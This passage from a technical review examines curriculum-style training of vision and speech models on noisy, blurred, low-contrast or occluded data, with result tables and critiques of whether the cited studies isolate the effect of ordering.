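| Training | Clean error (%) | Error on all corruptions (%) | Error without noise types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary + Gaussian epochs | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary + impulse epochs | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
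| AugMix | 25.2 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| AugMix + Gaussian epochs | 24.9 | 35.3 | 33.9 |
| AugMix + impulse epochs | 24.3 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

AugMix alone lowered corruption error by 15.7 points, about three times as much as Gaussian epochs did. Adding Gaussian epochs to AugMix lowered it by another 1.6 points. Adding noisy epochs to three other training methods lowered their corruption error by 2.8 to 6.0 points.

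These gains show that adding noise helped, but not that alternating was the best way to add it. Neither the main comparison nor the appendix includes a network trained on the same clean and noisy examples mixed within each batch. The closest test varied how often noisy epochs occurred.

| Gaussian noise | Clean error (%) | Error on all corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| After every 10 clean epochs | 24.9 | 47.5 |
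| After every 5 clean epochs | 25.0 | 46.3 |
| After every 2 clean epochs | 26.0 | 43.9 |
| Every second epoch | 28.3 | 42.3 |
| Every epoch | 43.4 | 50.7 |

Corruption error mostly fell as noisy epochs became more frequent, until every epoch was noisy. But more frequent noise also means more noisy data, so this could be the known effect of the proportion of noisy data rather than an effect of timing. The small gain in clean accuracy isn't evidence for alternating either, because Rusak and colleagues also found a slight gain in one network when they mixed clean and noisy data within each batch.

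The tables are also slightly inconsistent. The main result for Gaussian noise is 47.5%, and the stated schedule is noise after every five clean epochs. The appendix lists 46.3% for that schedule and 47.5% for noise after every ten. The difference is small compared with the gain over ordinary training.

On ImageNet, Wiemann and colleagues started from pre-trained networks and got smaller gains.

| Network and training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) |
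|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-50 + Gaussian epochs | 25.5 | 88.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 + impulse epochs | 25.1 | 87.3 | 61.8 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
| Vision transformer + Gaussian epochs | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer + impulse epochs | 20.0 | 67.7 | 54.7 |

The ImageNet-C errors are oddly high. The network's plain average error rate was 89.1%, compared with about 60% for ordinary ResNet-50 networks in earlier studies. Even at the lowest severity, it got 82.6% of images wrong. The test images or their processing probably differed from the usual set-up, so the size of the ImageNet-C gains is uncertain.

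In this table, ResNet-50 gained more from impulse noise and the transformer more from Gaussian noise. WideResNet is also convolutional, but it gained more from Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100-C. The proposed rule about architecture is therefore based on one ResNet and one transformer, which were also trained differently.

### From denoised to noisy images

A clean-to-noisy schedule needs clean images, which some fields don't have. Radar images and many medical scans are noisy from the start. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked around this by training a denoising network on the noisy images alone. They then trained their main model on the denoised images as an easy first phase, followed by the original noisy images. The finished model takes noisy images directly, so users don't need the denoiser.

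The main model was DINOv2, a self-supervised method that learns from unlabelled images by training a network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. To measure what the network had learned, Lu and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier on its features. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories with Gaussian noise, where σ is on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. At σ = 255, people cannot recognise many of the images.

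| Training | σ = 100, 200 epochs (%) | σ = 100, 1,000 epochs (%) | σ = 255, 200 epochs (%) | σ = 255, 1,000 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 55.4 | 71.6 | 35.8 | 56.8 |
| Denoised, then noisy | 68.1 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 59.0 |
| Denoised images in training and testing | 69.0 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 60.5 |

At σ = 100, the benefit of starting with denoised images shrank from 12.7 points after 200 epochs to 2.0 after 1,000, as one would expect if the schedule mainly speeds up learning. On the full ImageNet, after 100 epochs, the schedule added only 0.2 points at σ = 100 and 2.5 at σ = 255.

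For extreme noise, Lu and colleagues added a frozen copy of the network from the denoised phase. During noisy training, they also trained the main network to match the copy's output on the denoised version of each image. This raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.6% with 200 epochs of training at σ = 255. On the full ImageNet, it brought the total gain over noisy-only training to 4.8 points. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, because the frozen copy had trained on denoised images for 100 epochs, while the version without it used only 30 such epochs before switching to noisy images.

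The schedule also raises the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, when the noisy phase begins instead of letting it continue to fall. Lu and colleagues tested this restart and the use of denoised images separately at σ = 100. Denoised images alone produced nearly twice the gain of a restart alone, and combining them produced more than the sum of their separate gains. A network at the end of its learning-rate schedule may be updating too slowly to adapt to noise.

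A smaller experiment used real clean images of handwritten digits. A network with one hidden layer trained for 50 epochs on noisy digits and reached 64.6% accuracy on noisy test digits. Another trained for 30 epochs on clean digits and then 20 on noisy ones, and reached 83.1%. The second network had less training on noisy digits, but it also had access to clean data. Lu and colleagues didn't train a network on clean and noisy images shuffled together, either here or with DINOv2, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from the order.

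The schedule improved all five of the other self-supervised methods tested, by between 0.9 and 5.8 points. The gains varied even among methods that used the same transformer, so both the training method and the architecture appear to matter.

### Early data and model size

If early data can use up part of a network's capacity, larger networks should recover from it more easily. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested this by changing the first phase of training and keeping the second the same. For a model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, they measure the lasting harm as

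Δ(N) = final error after starting on other data − final error after starting on the target data.

Their first experiments used small image sets and simple fully connected networks of different widths. The "other data" were real images with random labels, so the noise was in the labels rather than the inputs. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and the second 120,000. A quarter of the second phase's updates also used randomly labelled images.

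Narrow networks that started on random labels stayed worse at the target task, but the gap nearly vanished in wide ones. Harwani and Zheng also compared the most active units at the end of each phase. Narrow networks reused more units, which fits the idea that they had less spare capacity but doesn't prove that the reuse caused their worse performance.

They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model spent the first half of its training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half on data that was three-quarters English. Models that started on something other than English ended with higher error on English at all three sizes.

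The English-first models also saw far more English (87.5% of their training data, compared with 37.5% for the others), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Training was also short, at about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter for the largest model and about 2.9 for the smallest, so limited training time could explain the gap, as could limited capacity.

Harwani and Zheng's remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later English data into the earlier phase. At each step, the model has a 30% chance of training on a fixed sample of English instead of the scheduled data. The sample contains a tenth of the English that the model would normally see later. Compared with keeping the two phases separate, this lowered error on English in every billion-parameter test, and also lowered the average error across English and the other data.

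*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) compares ordered training with random order more directly. Beyond a certain network size, adding units or layers reduced the advantage of a curriculum. Both studies suggest that order matters less when a network has spare capacity, but neither varied input noise in large modern image models.

### Ramping noise up or down in speech

Speech researchers usually measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and at −30 dB the noise has 1,000 times the power of the speech. A common curriculum starts at high ratios and gradually lowers them.

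In *Toward noise-robust whisper keyword spotting on headphones with in-earcup microphone*, Yang, Zhang and Huang (2025) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 18 whispered commands in increasingly noisy audio. Training began with signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 30 dB. The range then dropped by 10 dB at each of three further stages, ending at −30 to 0 dB. A second curriculum kept the noise range fixed and gradually replaced normal speech with whispers. The results below are F1 scores, which combine missed commands and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

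| Input and training | 0 dB | −10 dB | −20 dB | −30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer microphone, no curriculum | 0.788 | 0.753 | 0.637 | 0.551 |
| Outer microphone, rising noise | 0.828 | 0.783 | 0.685 | 0.583 |
| Outer microphone, rising share of whispers | 0.812 | 0.787 | 0.680 | 0.585 |
| Outer and inner microphones, no curriculum | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.760 | 0.676 |
| Outer and inner microphones, rising noise | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.742 | 0.645 |
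| Outer and inner microphones, rising share of whispers | 0.845 | 0.826 | 0.781 | 0.690 |

Rising noise helped when the network had only the outer microphone, but hurt when it also had one inside the ear cup. Yang and colleagues suggest that the ear cup blocks some sounds better than others, so the noise inside it doesn't rise in step with the noise outside. The whisper curriculum helped in both cases, but its early stages also gave the network examples of the commands in normal speech. The team didn't test falling noise or a shuffled version of either curriculum.

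*Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (Teng, Zhang and Saitoh, 2026) compares opposite orders. Its lip-reading system first predicts phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from video, and a translation model then turns them into sentences. Because the predictions contain mistakes, a translation model trained only on correct phonemes is poorly prepared for them.

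The translation model trained on up to three kinds of input: correct phonemes, phonemes with random errors at about 20% of positions, and real guesses from the lip-reader. To get realistic guesses, Teng and colleagues split the videos into five parts and had each lip-reader guess phonemes only for the part it hadn't trained on. The table gives the percentage of words wrong on LRS3, a collection of TED talks, for three versions of the lip-reader.

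| Training of the translation model | Base | ResFiLM | FiLMFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct phonemes only | 41.29 | 30.15 | 32.56 |
| All three kinds mixed | 40.28 | 30.19 | 32.38 |
| Real guesses in both phases | 37.66 | 30.31 | 31.95 |
| Random errors → real guesses → real guesses from LRS3 | 36.08 | 29.71 | 31.28 |
| Real guesses → random errors → correct phonemes | 41.00 | 30.13 | 32.43 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the order is critical, but their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the last phase matters most. The forward schedule ends on the kind of input used in the test, while the reversed one ends on correct phonemes and scored almost the same as training on correct phonemes alone.

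The third and fourth rows give a fairer comparison, since both schedules end on real guesses. Starting with random errors lowered the error rate by 0.6 to 1.6 points. But it also added ten epochs of training, so the gain could come from more training or more varied data.

The mixture isn't a proper shuffled version of the forward schedule either. It includes correct phonemes, which the forward schedule leaves out, and was used in a single phase of training on LRS3 alone. A two-phase mixture on both datasets did about the same for two of the lip-readers. Its listed error for the Base version is 30.32%, which would be far better than the forward schedule's but is probably a misprint for a figure near 40%. On LRS2, a second dataset taken from BBC programmes, five of the six figures for the reversed schedule match those for single-phase training on real guesses exactly, which suggests a copying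 mistake.

### The shuffled control

To claim that order helped, researchers need to compare a model trained on the schedule with one trained on exactly the same examples in random order. Both training runs must include each kind of damage at the same severities and the same number of times, with the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule.

For Wiemann and colleagues' main experiments, this would mean adding noise to about one image in six in every batch, instead of to every image in one epoch out of six, with the same reduction in updates for the noisy images. For Lu and colleagues' 200-epoch experiment, it would mean shuffling 70% denoised and 30% noisy images together throughout training, with the same restart after 140 epochs.

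A falling learning rate complicates the comparison because it gives later examples less influence. Teng and colleagues cut the rate tenfold at each change of phase, so under their reversed schedule the model was updated much more strongly on real guesses than on correct phonemes. Shuffling the examples spreads each kind evenly across the high and low rates. Repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate would show whether the order still matters.

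A schedule that ends on test-like data may beat a full shuffle only because of that ending. To test whether the earlier order matters, researchers can keep the final phase fixed and shuffle everything before it. In the phoneme study, they would mix the random errors with the first set of real guesses, then finish on the guesses from LRS3 as before.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) tested thousands of orderings, including easy-first, hard-first and random ones, while the amount of training data grew over time. On standard image sets, random order did as well as the others or better, so any benefit came from the growing dataset. Easy-first training helped when training time was short or the data were noisy, but hard-first training did not.

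## Starting with blurred, low-contrast or colourless images

A developmental curriculum trains a network on blurred, low-contrast or colourless images first and gradually restores their full quality. This order imitates human infancy, when vision starts out poor and improves over months and years.

### Poor vision in infancy

Three-month-old infants need about 50 times as much contrast as adults to see a pattern, according to research that Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) review in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*. Acuity, the ability to see fine detail, approaches adult levels between six and twelve months. Colour vision is also poor for the first four to six months.

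One hypothesis is that this slow start is useful. An infant who cannot see fine detail has to combine information from larger areas, and so learns to recognise things by their overall arrangement. By the time the infant can see fine detail, it is already used to relying on large-scale structure.

The human evidence comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens and block patterned vision until surgeons remove them. By then the retina has matured, so the child's first clear view is sharper and more colourful than a newborn's. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Nunna and colleagues, 2025) summarises findings that these children can tell faces apart by local features but fail to notice changes in how the features are arranged, and that they are much worse at recognising greyscale pictures than colour ones.

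These findings fit the hypothesis, but the children missed all early patterned vision, not just its blurry stage, so the deprivation itself could have caused their difficulties. Jinsi and colleagues add that studies of recovered sight are hard to interpret because the visual system keeps maturing regardless of what a child sees. In a network, researchers can change the early images while keeping everything else the same.

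In 2018, Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise faces, starting with blurred images. As Yoshihara and colleagues describe the study, a network trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones could recognise faces across a wide range of blur. A network trained only on sharp faces recognised only sharp ones, and one trained on sharp faces and then blurred ones recognised only blurred ones. When Jang and Tong repeated the blurred-to-sharp schedule in 2021, networks learned to tolerate blur in faces but not in objects in general.

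### The claim of lasting damage

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2018) argued that training a network on blurred images early on permanently harms it. They compared this to critical periods in animals, such as the weeks when closing a kitten's eye permanently impairs its vision. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, summarise the claim as an irreversible loss of accuracy when the first epochs use blurred images.

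This does not directly contradict Vogelsang and colleagues, because one claim is about accuracy on sharp images and the other is about tolerance of blur. A network could become somewhat less accurate on sharp images while tolerating blur better.

### Gains that fade when the blur stops

In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs at five levels of detail. The blurriest set kept only patterns with up to about six cycles of light and dark across the image. The next three sets raised that limit to about 18, 30 and 48 cycles, and the last was unfiltered.

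A network trained only on unfiltered images scored 60% on unfiltered test images and 0% on the blurriest. A second network trained on the five sets in order, starting with the blurriest. It learned to classify the blurriest images, but its accuracy on them fell to 0% as soon as training moved to the next set. A third network trained in the same order but kept some images from every earlier set. It scored 32% on the blurriest images and 51% on unfiltered ones.

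Keeping the blurred images therefore preserved the gain but lowered performance on unfiltered images by nine points. Part of that loss may be because the third network trained on unfiltered images only in the last stage, when they made up half of the data. Avberšek and colleagues did not train a network on all five sets in random order from the start, so the benefit of the progression itself is unknown.

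Yoshihara and colleagues compared blurred-to-sharp training with training on a steady mixture of blurred and sharp images. The blurred-to-sharp schedule began with a blur of four pixels, reduced it by one pixel every ten epochs, and used sharp images for the last 20 of its 60 epochs. The resulting network tolerated blur only slightly better than one trained on sharp images throughout, and much less well than one trained on the mixture. The learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its starting value by the sharp phase, so even small updates were enough to leave the network with little tolerance of blur. Longer training and other learning rates did not help. With 1,000 categories, the schedule had no advantage over training on sharp images throughout.

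The schedule also raised shape bias less than the mixture did, and constant blur raised it the most.

Jinsi and colleagues instead measured how well a network learns to classify ordinary images after starting on blurred ones. They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 everyday categories such as "dog" and "truck". The blur began at five pixels and fell to zero over the first 50 epochs, either steadily or quickly at first. They trained ten networks for each condition.

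With greyscale images, both blur schedules led to higher accuracy than training on sharp images throughout, and the steady one did slightly better. With colour images, all the networks finished with about the same accuracy. The benefit of blur with greyscale images persisted when the networks went on to learn ImageNet's categories, including narrow ones such as dog breeds. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that networks that can use colour rely on it and so gain less from attending to shape. But the colour networks were more accurate overall, so removing colour to benefit from blur would reduce accuracy.

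The effect was also less apparent when the learning rate fell on a schedule, as it does in most modern training. These experiments did not test the models on damaged images, so they are not evidence of robustness. They are evidence against a general rule that early blur does lasting damage, since it left accuracy unchanged with colour images and improved it with greyscale ones.

### A curriculum that keeps some blur

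Raj and Gandhi dispute the claim that early blur does lasting damage. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, they train for 13 epochs with a blur of two pixels, 27 with a blur of one pixel and 160 on sharp images. On 100 ImageNet categories, they start with a blur of eight pixels and halve it in steps over the first 20 of 100 epochs.

Raj and Gandhi found that their networks, like those in the earlier studies, initially forgot how to handle blur once the images became sharp. They therefore added a replay step, which picks each image's blur level from all those used so far, in proportion to the length of each stage. With replay on CIFAR-10, 20% of images in the "sharp" phase are still blurred, and about 36% are blurred over the whole run.

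Compared with ordinary training, the curriculum lowered the average error on corrupted images in all seven combinations of network and dataset tested, by 0.6 to 8.3 points. ConvNeXt, the most modern of the convolutional networks, improved the least. The curriculum also raised error on clean images in every case, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. ResNet-50's error rose more on clean images (5.0 points) than it fell on corrupted ones (2.8).

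Another experiment varied the schedule for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Average error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.43 | 24.60 |
| Blurred to sharp, with replay | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| 20% of images blurred throughout | 6.18 | 18.02 |
| Share of blurred images falls gradually | 6.33 | 20.28 |
| 20 blurred epochs, then 180 sharp | 20.21 | 23.52 |
| Sharp to blurred | 14.95 | 35.98 |

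The third row is the most relevant to whether order matters, because a constant 20% share of blurred images, with no curriculum, produced almost all of the improvement. The curriculum improved on this by another 0.44 points, but it also used more blurred images and two levels of blur instead of one. In the main comparison, the same curriculum on the same network and dataset averaged 18.78% over three runs, 1.2 points worse than in this table. The 0.44-point advantage could therefore easily be chance.

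The last row does not isolate the effect of order either, because the sharp-to-blurred schedule spent 160 of its 200 epochs on the heaviest blur, while the blurred-to-sharp schedule spent 160 on mostly sharp images.

The high clean error in the fifth row is puzzling. Raj and Gandhi attribute it to forgetting, but a network that had forgotten about blur should still do well on the sharp images that filled its last 180 epochs. If the figure is correct, it looks like the lasting damage that Achille and colleagues described. The result is also far worse than any in the studies by Avberšek or Jinsi and their colleagues, so the experiment needs repeating.

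Raj and Gandhi accept that the critical-period account holds for clean accuracy, but argue that the gain in robustness outweighs the drop in accuracy. Their main results cannot show how much of that drop early blur caused, because replay continues to the end of training. The steady mixture also raised clean error, by about 0.75 points compared with 1.2 for the curriculum.

### Acuity, contrast and colour together

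One such curriculum covers the development of human vision from birth to age 25. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to decades of measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision. (This is a different team from the Lu and colleagues who trained on denoised images.) Each training epoch represents a fixed number of months, and the curves determine how much to degrade the images at each age.

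Acuity sets the width of a Gaussian blur. For an image w pixels wide and a relative acuity of x, where 1 is normal adult vision,

blur = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100x).

A newborn's acuity is about 20/600, which means a newborn sees at 20 feet what an adult can see at 600 feet. For an image 224 pixels wide, that gives a blur of about nine pixels, compared with a barely noticeable 0.3 pixels for adult acuity.

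Each pixel is S times its full-colour value plus (1 − S) times its grey value, where S is colour sensitivity at a given age, from 0 to 1.

The contrast step is less familiar. It first splits the image into wave patterns of different widths and directions, using a Fourier transform, and measures the power of each. It then deletes every pattern whose power is below

T = β · P · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

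where P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity at age t in months, from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. In one of the main versions, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If C is 0 at birth, the step deletes any pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. At full sensitivity, C is 1 and nothing is deleted.

Unlike the low contrast in ImageNet-C, this step removes only the weak patterns and leaves the strong ones at full strength. In most photographs, fine patterns have much less power than coarse ones, so the step mainly removes fine detail.

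Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small dataset and chose three versions, which they used unchanged on larger datasets. The versions advance the simulated age by four, two and one months per epoch, so in a run of 300 epochs they would reach age 25 after 75, 150 and 300 epochs. The slowest version therefore degrades images for most of its training.

For ResNet-50 on ecoset, ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest version raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The middle version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The slowest reached 0.90, within the human range of about 0.88 to 0.96, but lost still more accuracy. A small amount of degradation therefore did no visible harm to accuracy on clean images, but a larger amount reduced it. Most of these figures come from one network per condition.

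Lu and colleagues also trained eight other architectures with the middle version: AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNet-V2, ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and two vision transformers. Shape bias rose substantially in all of them, including the transformers, so the effect doesn't depend on convolution. They trained each architecture only once, which is too few runs to rank them.

To find out which degradation mattered, they trained networks on every combination of reduced acuity, contrast and colour. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three together in this experiment. Acuity alone gave 0.41, and acuity with colour gave 0.44. This could explain why blur alone had such weak effects on shape bias in earlier studies. But contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast-only network trained on degraded images for longer. Training on each kind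 of degradation for the same length of time would show whether the difference came from the kind of degradation or its duration.

### Order, shape bias and robustness

Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same levels of degradation in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in order of age had a clearly higher shape bias than the one trained in random order, on average over three runs. They list a single learning rate for all training, so a falling rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

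The shuffled control is good evidence that order affected shape bias. In the phoneme experiments, one order could have done better because it ended on data that resembled the test. That explanation is less convincing here because the ordered schedule ends on sharp, textured photographs, which should push the network back towards texture and lower its shape bias.

There is no such control for robustness. Lu and colleagues tested the middle version on 16 kinds of damage at five severities. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinarily trained network on images damaged by noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on a group that included pixelation, JPEG compression and missing pixels. These ratios are hard to interpret without the accuracies themselves, because a rise from 5% to 10% and one from 40% to 80% are both a doubling. The standard image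 alterations used to train both networks included some random Gaussian blur, so the baseline was not trained strictly on clean images.

Contrast was also the most useful part of the curriculum for robustness. Networks trained with only the acuity or colour stages improved on motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression, but hardly at all on noise or weather. Training with contrast raised both shape bias and robustness, but it could have raised each separately, without the shape bias causing the robustness. When Yoshihara and colleagues trained a network on a mix of blurred and sharp images, it tolerated blur about as well as people do, although its shape bias barely rose.

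A high shape bias does not guarantee that a network can use overall shape. Lu and colleagues tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of scenes whose elements are arranged to form a hidden object, such as a teapot made from city buildings. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images typically has a high shape bias, but it named the hidden shape in only 14.3% of the scenes. A network trained with the slowest version of the developmental curriculum named it in 36.2%, and one trained in the ordinary way named it in 8.7%.

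### Learning from unlabelled video

Cai and colleagues extended the idea to self-supervised learning from video in a 2025 preprint, and Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a later version at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. In the preprint, colour saturation rises over five stages from 20–36% to 84–100%, and blur falls from four pixels to zero. A third component trains the network to produce similar features for neighbouring video frames. All three last for 30 epochs.

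The first experiment used videos filmed by circling everyday objects. The networks learned without labels, and a simple classifier then sorted their features into ten categories. For a ResNet trained with SimCLR, which matches different views of the same image, the corruption error was 84.4% when colour increased in order over five stages, 87.3% when every batch mixed the stages at random, 90.8% with full colour throughout and 95.2% in reverse order. Combining colour, blur and neighbouring frames lowered it to 72.3%.

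The comparison with random mixing is close to the ideal test of whether order matters, but the ordered schedule ended on nearly full-colour images, which most resembled the test images. The second experiment deals with this problem by using the developmental stages, in order or shuffled, for the first 30% of training and standard training for the remaining 70%. The networks learned from about 35,000 frames recorded by a camera on one child's head. Cai and colleagues tested them on corrupted ImageNet photographs in 15 categories and on cue-conflict images in three categories.

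| Training method and network | Corruption error: ordered / shuffled / standard (%) | Shape bias: ordered / shuffled / standard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 71.4 / 80.4 / 77.3 | 20.7 / 13.8 / 20.7 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 63.9 / 73.3 / 71.5 | 41.7 / 37.5 / 37.5 |
| DINO, transformer | 69.8 / 77.3 / 69.8 | 23.3 / 10.0 / 20.0 |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.5 / 88.7 / 78.4 | 25.9 / 22.2 / 22.2 |

The ordered schedule gave lower corruption error than the shuffled one in all four cases, by 7.5 to 22.2 points. This is the best evidence so far that a degraded-to-clean order can improve robustness, and the benefit lasted through a long period of standard training. That training probably helped preserve the benefit, because SimCLR and DINO normally include random blur and greyscale.

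Two things weaken the case. The ordered networks kept matching neighbouring frames during the second phase, and Cai and colleagues do not say whether the shuffled ones did. If they did not, some of the difference comes from the training objective rather than the order. The shuffled networks also did worse than standard training in every case, which is surprising because adding blurred images usually helps. The ordered networks had a smaller advantage over standard training, of zero to 11.9 points.

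The shape-bias results are much weaker than the corruption results. Cai and colleagues conclude that the curriculum makes networks rely more on shape, but the percentages are consistent with only 24 to 30 images per row. The difference between 25.9% and 22.2%, for example, is one image in 27. In the same row, the shuffled and standard networks had identical shape bias but corruption errors 10 points apart, so corruption error can differ without a difference in shape bias.

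### Why degradation failed with artificial textures

These gains seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that degraded training images did not reduce reliance on a texture that perfectly predicted the answer. When they trained whole networks this way on CIFAR-10, the networks had zero accuracy on conflict images and chose the texture's class for 98.1% of them.

One possible explanation is that the degradations removed natural texture but not the artificial texture. In the two-cue example, degradation shifts a model towards cue B only if it makes cue A relatively less reliable. Blur and the contrast step should make texture less reliable in ordinary photographs, where it is mostly fine and faint, but an artificial texture can be coarse or strong enough to survive.

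A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels keeps 73% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, but less than 1% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every four. A network could still easily identify the coarser stripes.

The contrast step can keep one texture and remove another of equal contrast. For example, an image might be 224 pixels wide, with an average brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as its strongest component. Regular stripes that rise and fall by 0.1 concentrate their power in a single wave pattern, which has 1% of the power of the average. That is 100 times the newborn threshold of 0.01%, so the step leaves the stripes unchanged. Random grain with the same overall contrast spreads its power over about 50,000 patterns. Each pattern then has roughly 1/250 of the threshold power, so the step removes the grain.

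None of these studies tested this explanation directly, so it is an inference. The texture must have survived Park and colleagues' degradation, because a classifier cannot learn to use a texture that is missing from its training images. But they do not describe the degradation in enough detail to show why the texture survived.

Another result from the experiments with artificial shapes and textures gives the explanation some support. A small transformer whose training began with images that emphasised structure, such as silhouettes and edges, reached 64.3% accuracy on conflict images, compared with 3.8% after ordinary training. Making texture useless early in training therefore helped much more than merely degrading the images.

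Researchers could test this explanation directly by applying the developmental curriculum to photographs with artificial textures of varying coarseness. At each stage, they could train a separate classifier to predict the object from the texture alone. If the explanation is right, shape bias should rise only when that classifier's accuracy falls.

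## Occlusion: recognising an object from its visible part

Occlusion covers part of an object and leaves the rest clear, whereas blur and low contrast weaken the whole image. A van parked in front of a bicycle hides the back wheel and adds its own edges, colours and textures. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) treats the missing evidence about the object and the distracting features of the occluder as separate causes of error.

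A simple filter can often use neighbouring pixels to repair impulse noise, but an occluder covers a connected region, so the neighbours of a hidden pixel are hidden too. The image also doesn't mark where that region ends, whereas a system that loses an input channel can often detect which one is missing.

The share of an object that is hidden is only a rough measure of how severe the occlusion is. Suppose an object has five parts of equal size that provide independent evidence, so their log ratios add up, as those of cues A and B did. If the ratios favour the correct answer by 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 8. Covering the first part removes half of this evidence, but covering any other part removes only an eighth. If a blank sheet covers the first part and adds no evidence, the remaining total of 4 still gives the right answer. If the occluder instead looks like part of something else and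 contributes −5, the total is −1 and the answer is wrong.

### Real occlusion and human accuracy

Most early tests used artificial occluders and few kinds of object. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) introduced a larger benchmark with real occlusion, called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO). It has about 88,000 images in 23 classes, mostly animals, cropped from videos in which other things naturally blocked the view. The images are grouped into three levels of occlusion: none, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden.

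Kassaw and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on unoccluded IRUO images only, then compared them with 20 people on 552 test images, 184 at each occlusion level. Each person labelled 200 images, and the researchers excluded two people who did much worse than others on the same images.

| Accuracy (%) | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
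|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Swin | 91.8 | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| DeiT with CutMix | 88.6 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| ViT-B | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

The best network was Swin, a vision transformer, trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. It trailed people by 2.5 percentage points when up to half of the object was hidden and by 2.8 points when more than half was. The larger gap is about five images out of 184, so it could easily be chance. People lost almost 15 points from the first occlusion level to the last, so much of Swin's 17-point drop was probably unavoidable.

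This near-parity applies only to large, sharp images, because Kassaw and colleagues removed small and blurred ones from the human test. On the full test set of about 26,400 images, Swin with Mixup scored 89.4%, 76.0% and 59.7% at the three levels, but nobody measured human accuracy on that set.

Kassaw and colleagues also observed that every network lost accuracy at about the same rate, so the best way to improve accuracy on occluded images may be to improve it on ordinary ones. On the full test set, networks lost similar amounts, between 29 and 35 points from the first occlusion level to the last. But Swin with Mixup kept 67% of its original accuracy and CompositionalNet kept only 48%, so Swin with Mixup was more robust by that measure.

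### Types of occluder

Kassaw and colleagues also added artificial occluders to unoccluded images. Every column of figures in the table except the first shows accuracy with more than half of the object hidden.

| Accuracy (%) | No occluder | Real occluders | White boxes | Noise boxes | Zebra-print boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4 | 59.7 | 75.8 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
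| DeiT with Mixup | 86.8 | 56.8 | 73.0 | 79.9 | 41.1 | 73.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 51.4 | 26.7 | 51.0 |
| ViT-B | 80.0 | 47.7 | 31.7 | 36.6 | 15.6 | 35.4 |

Zebra-print boxes roughly halved the accuracy of DeiT and ResNeXt compared with other boxes. Zebra is one of IRUO's classes, so the stripes may have provided evidence for a wrong answer as well as hiding the object. For most networks, real occluders lowered accuracy more than plain boxes did, but the images with real occluders may also have been harder for other reasons, such as a second animal in the frame.

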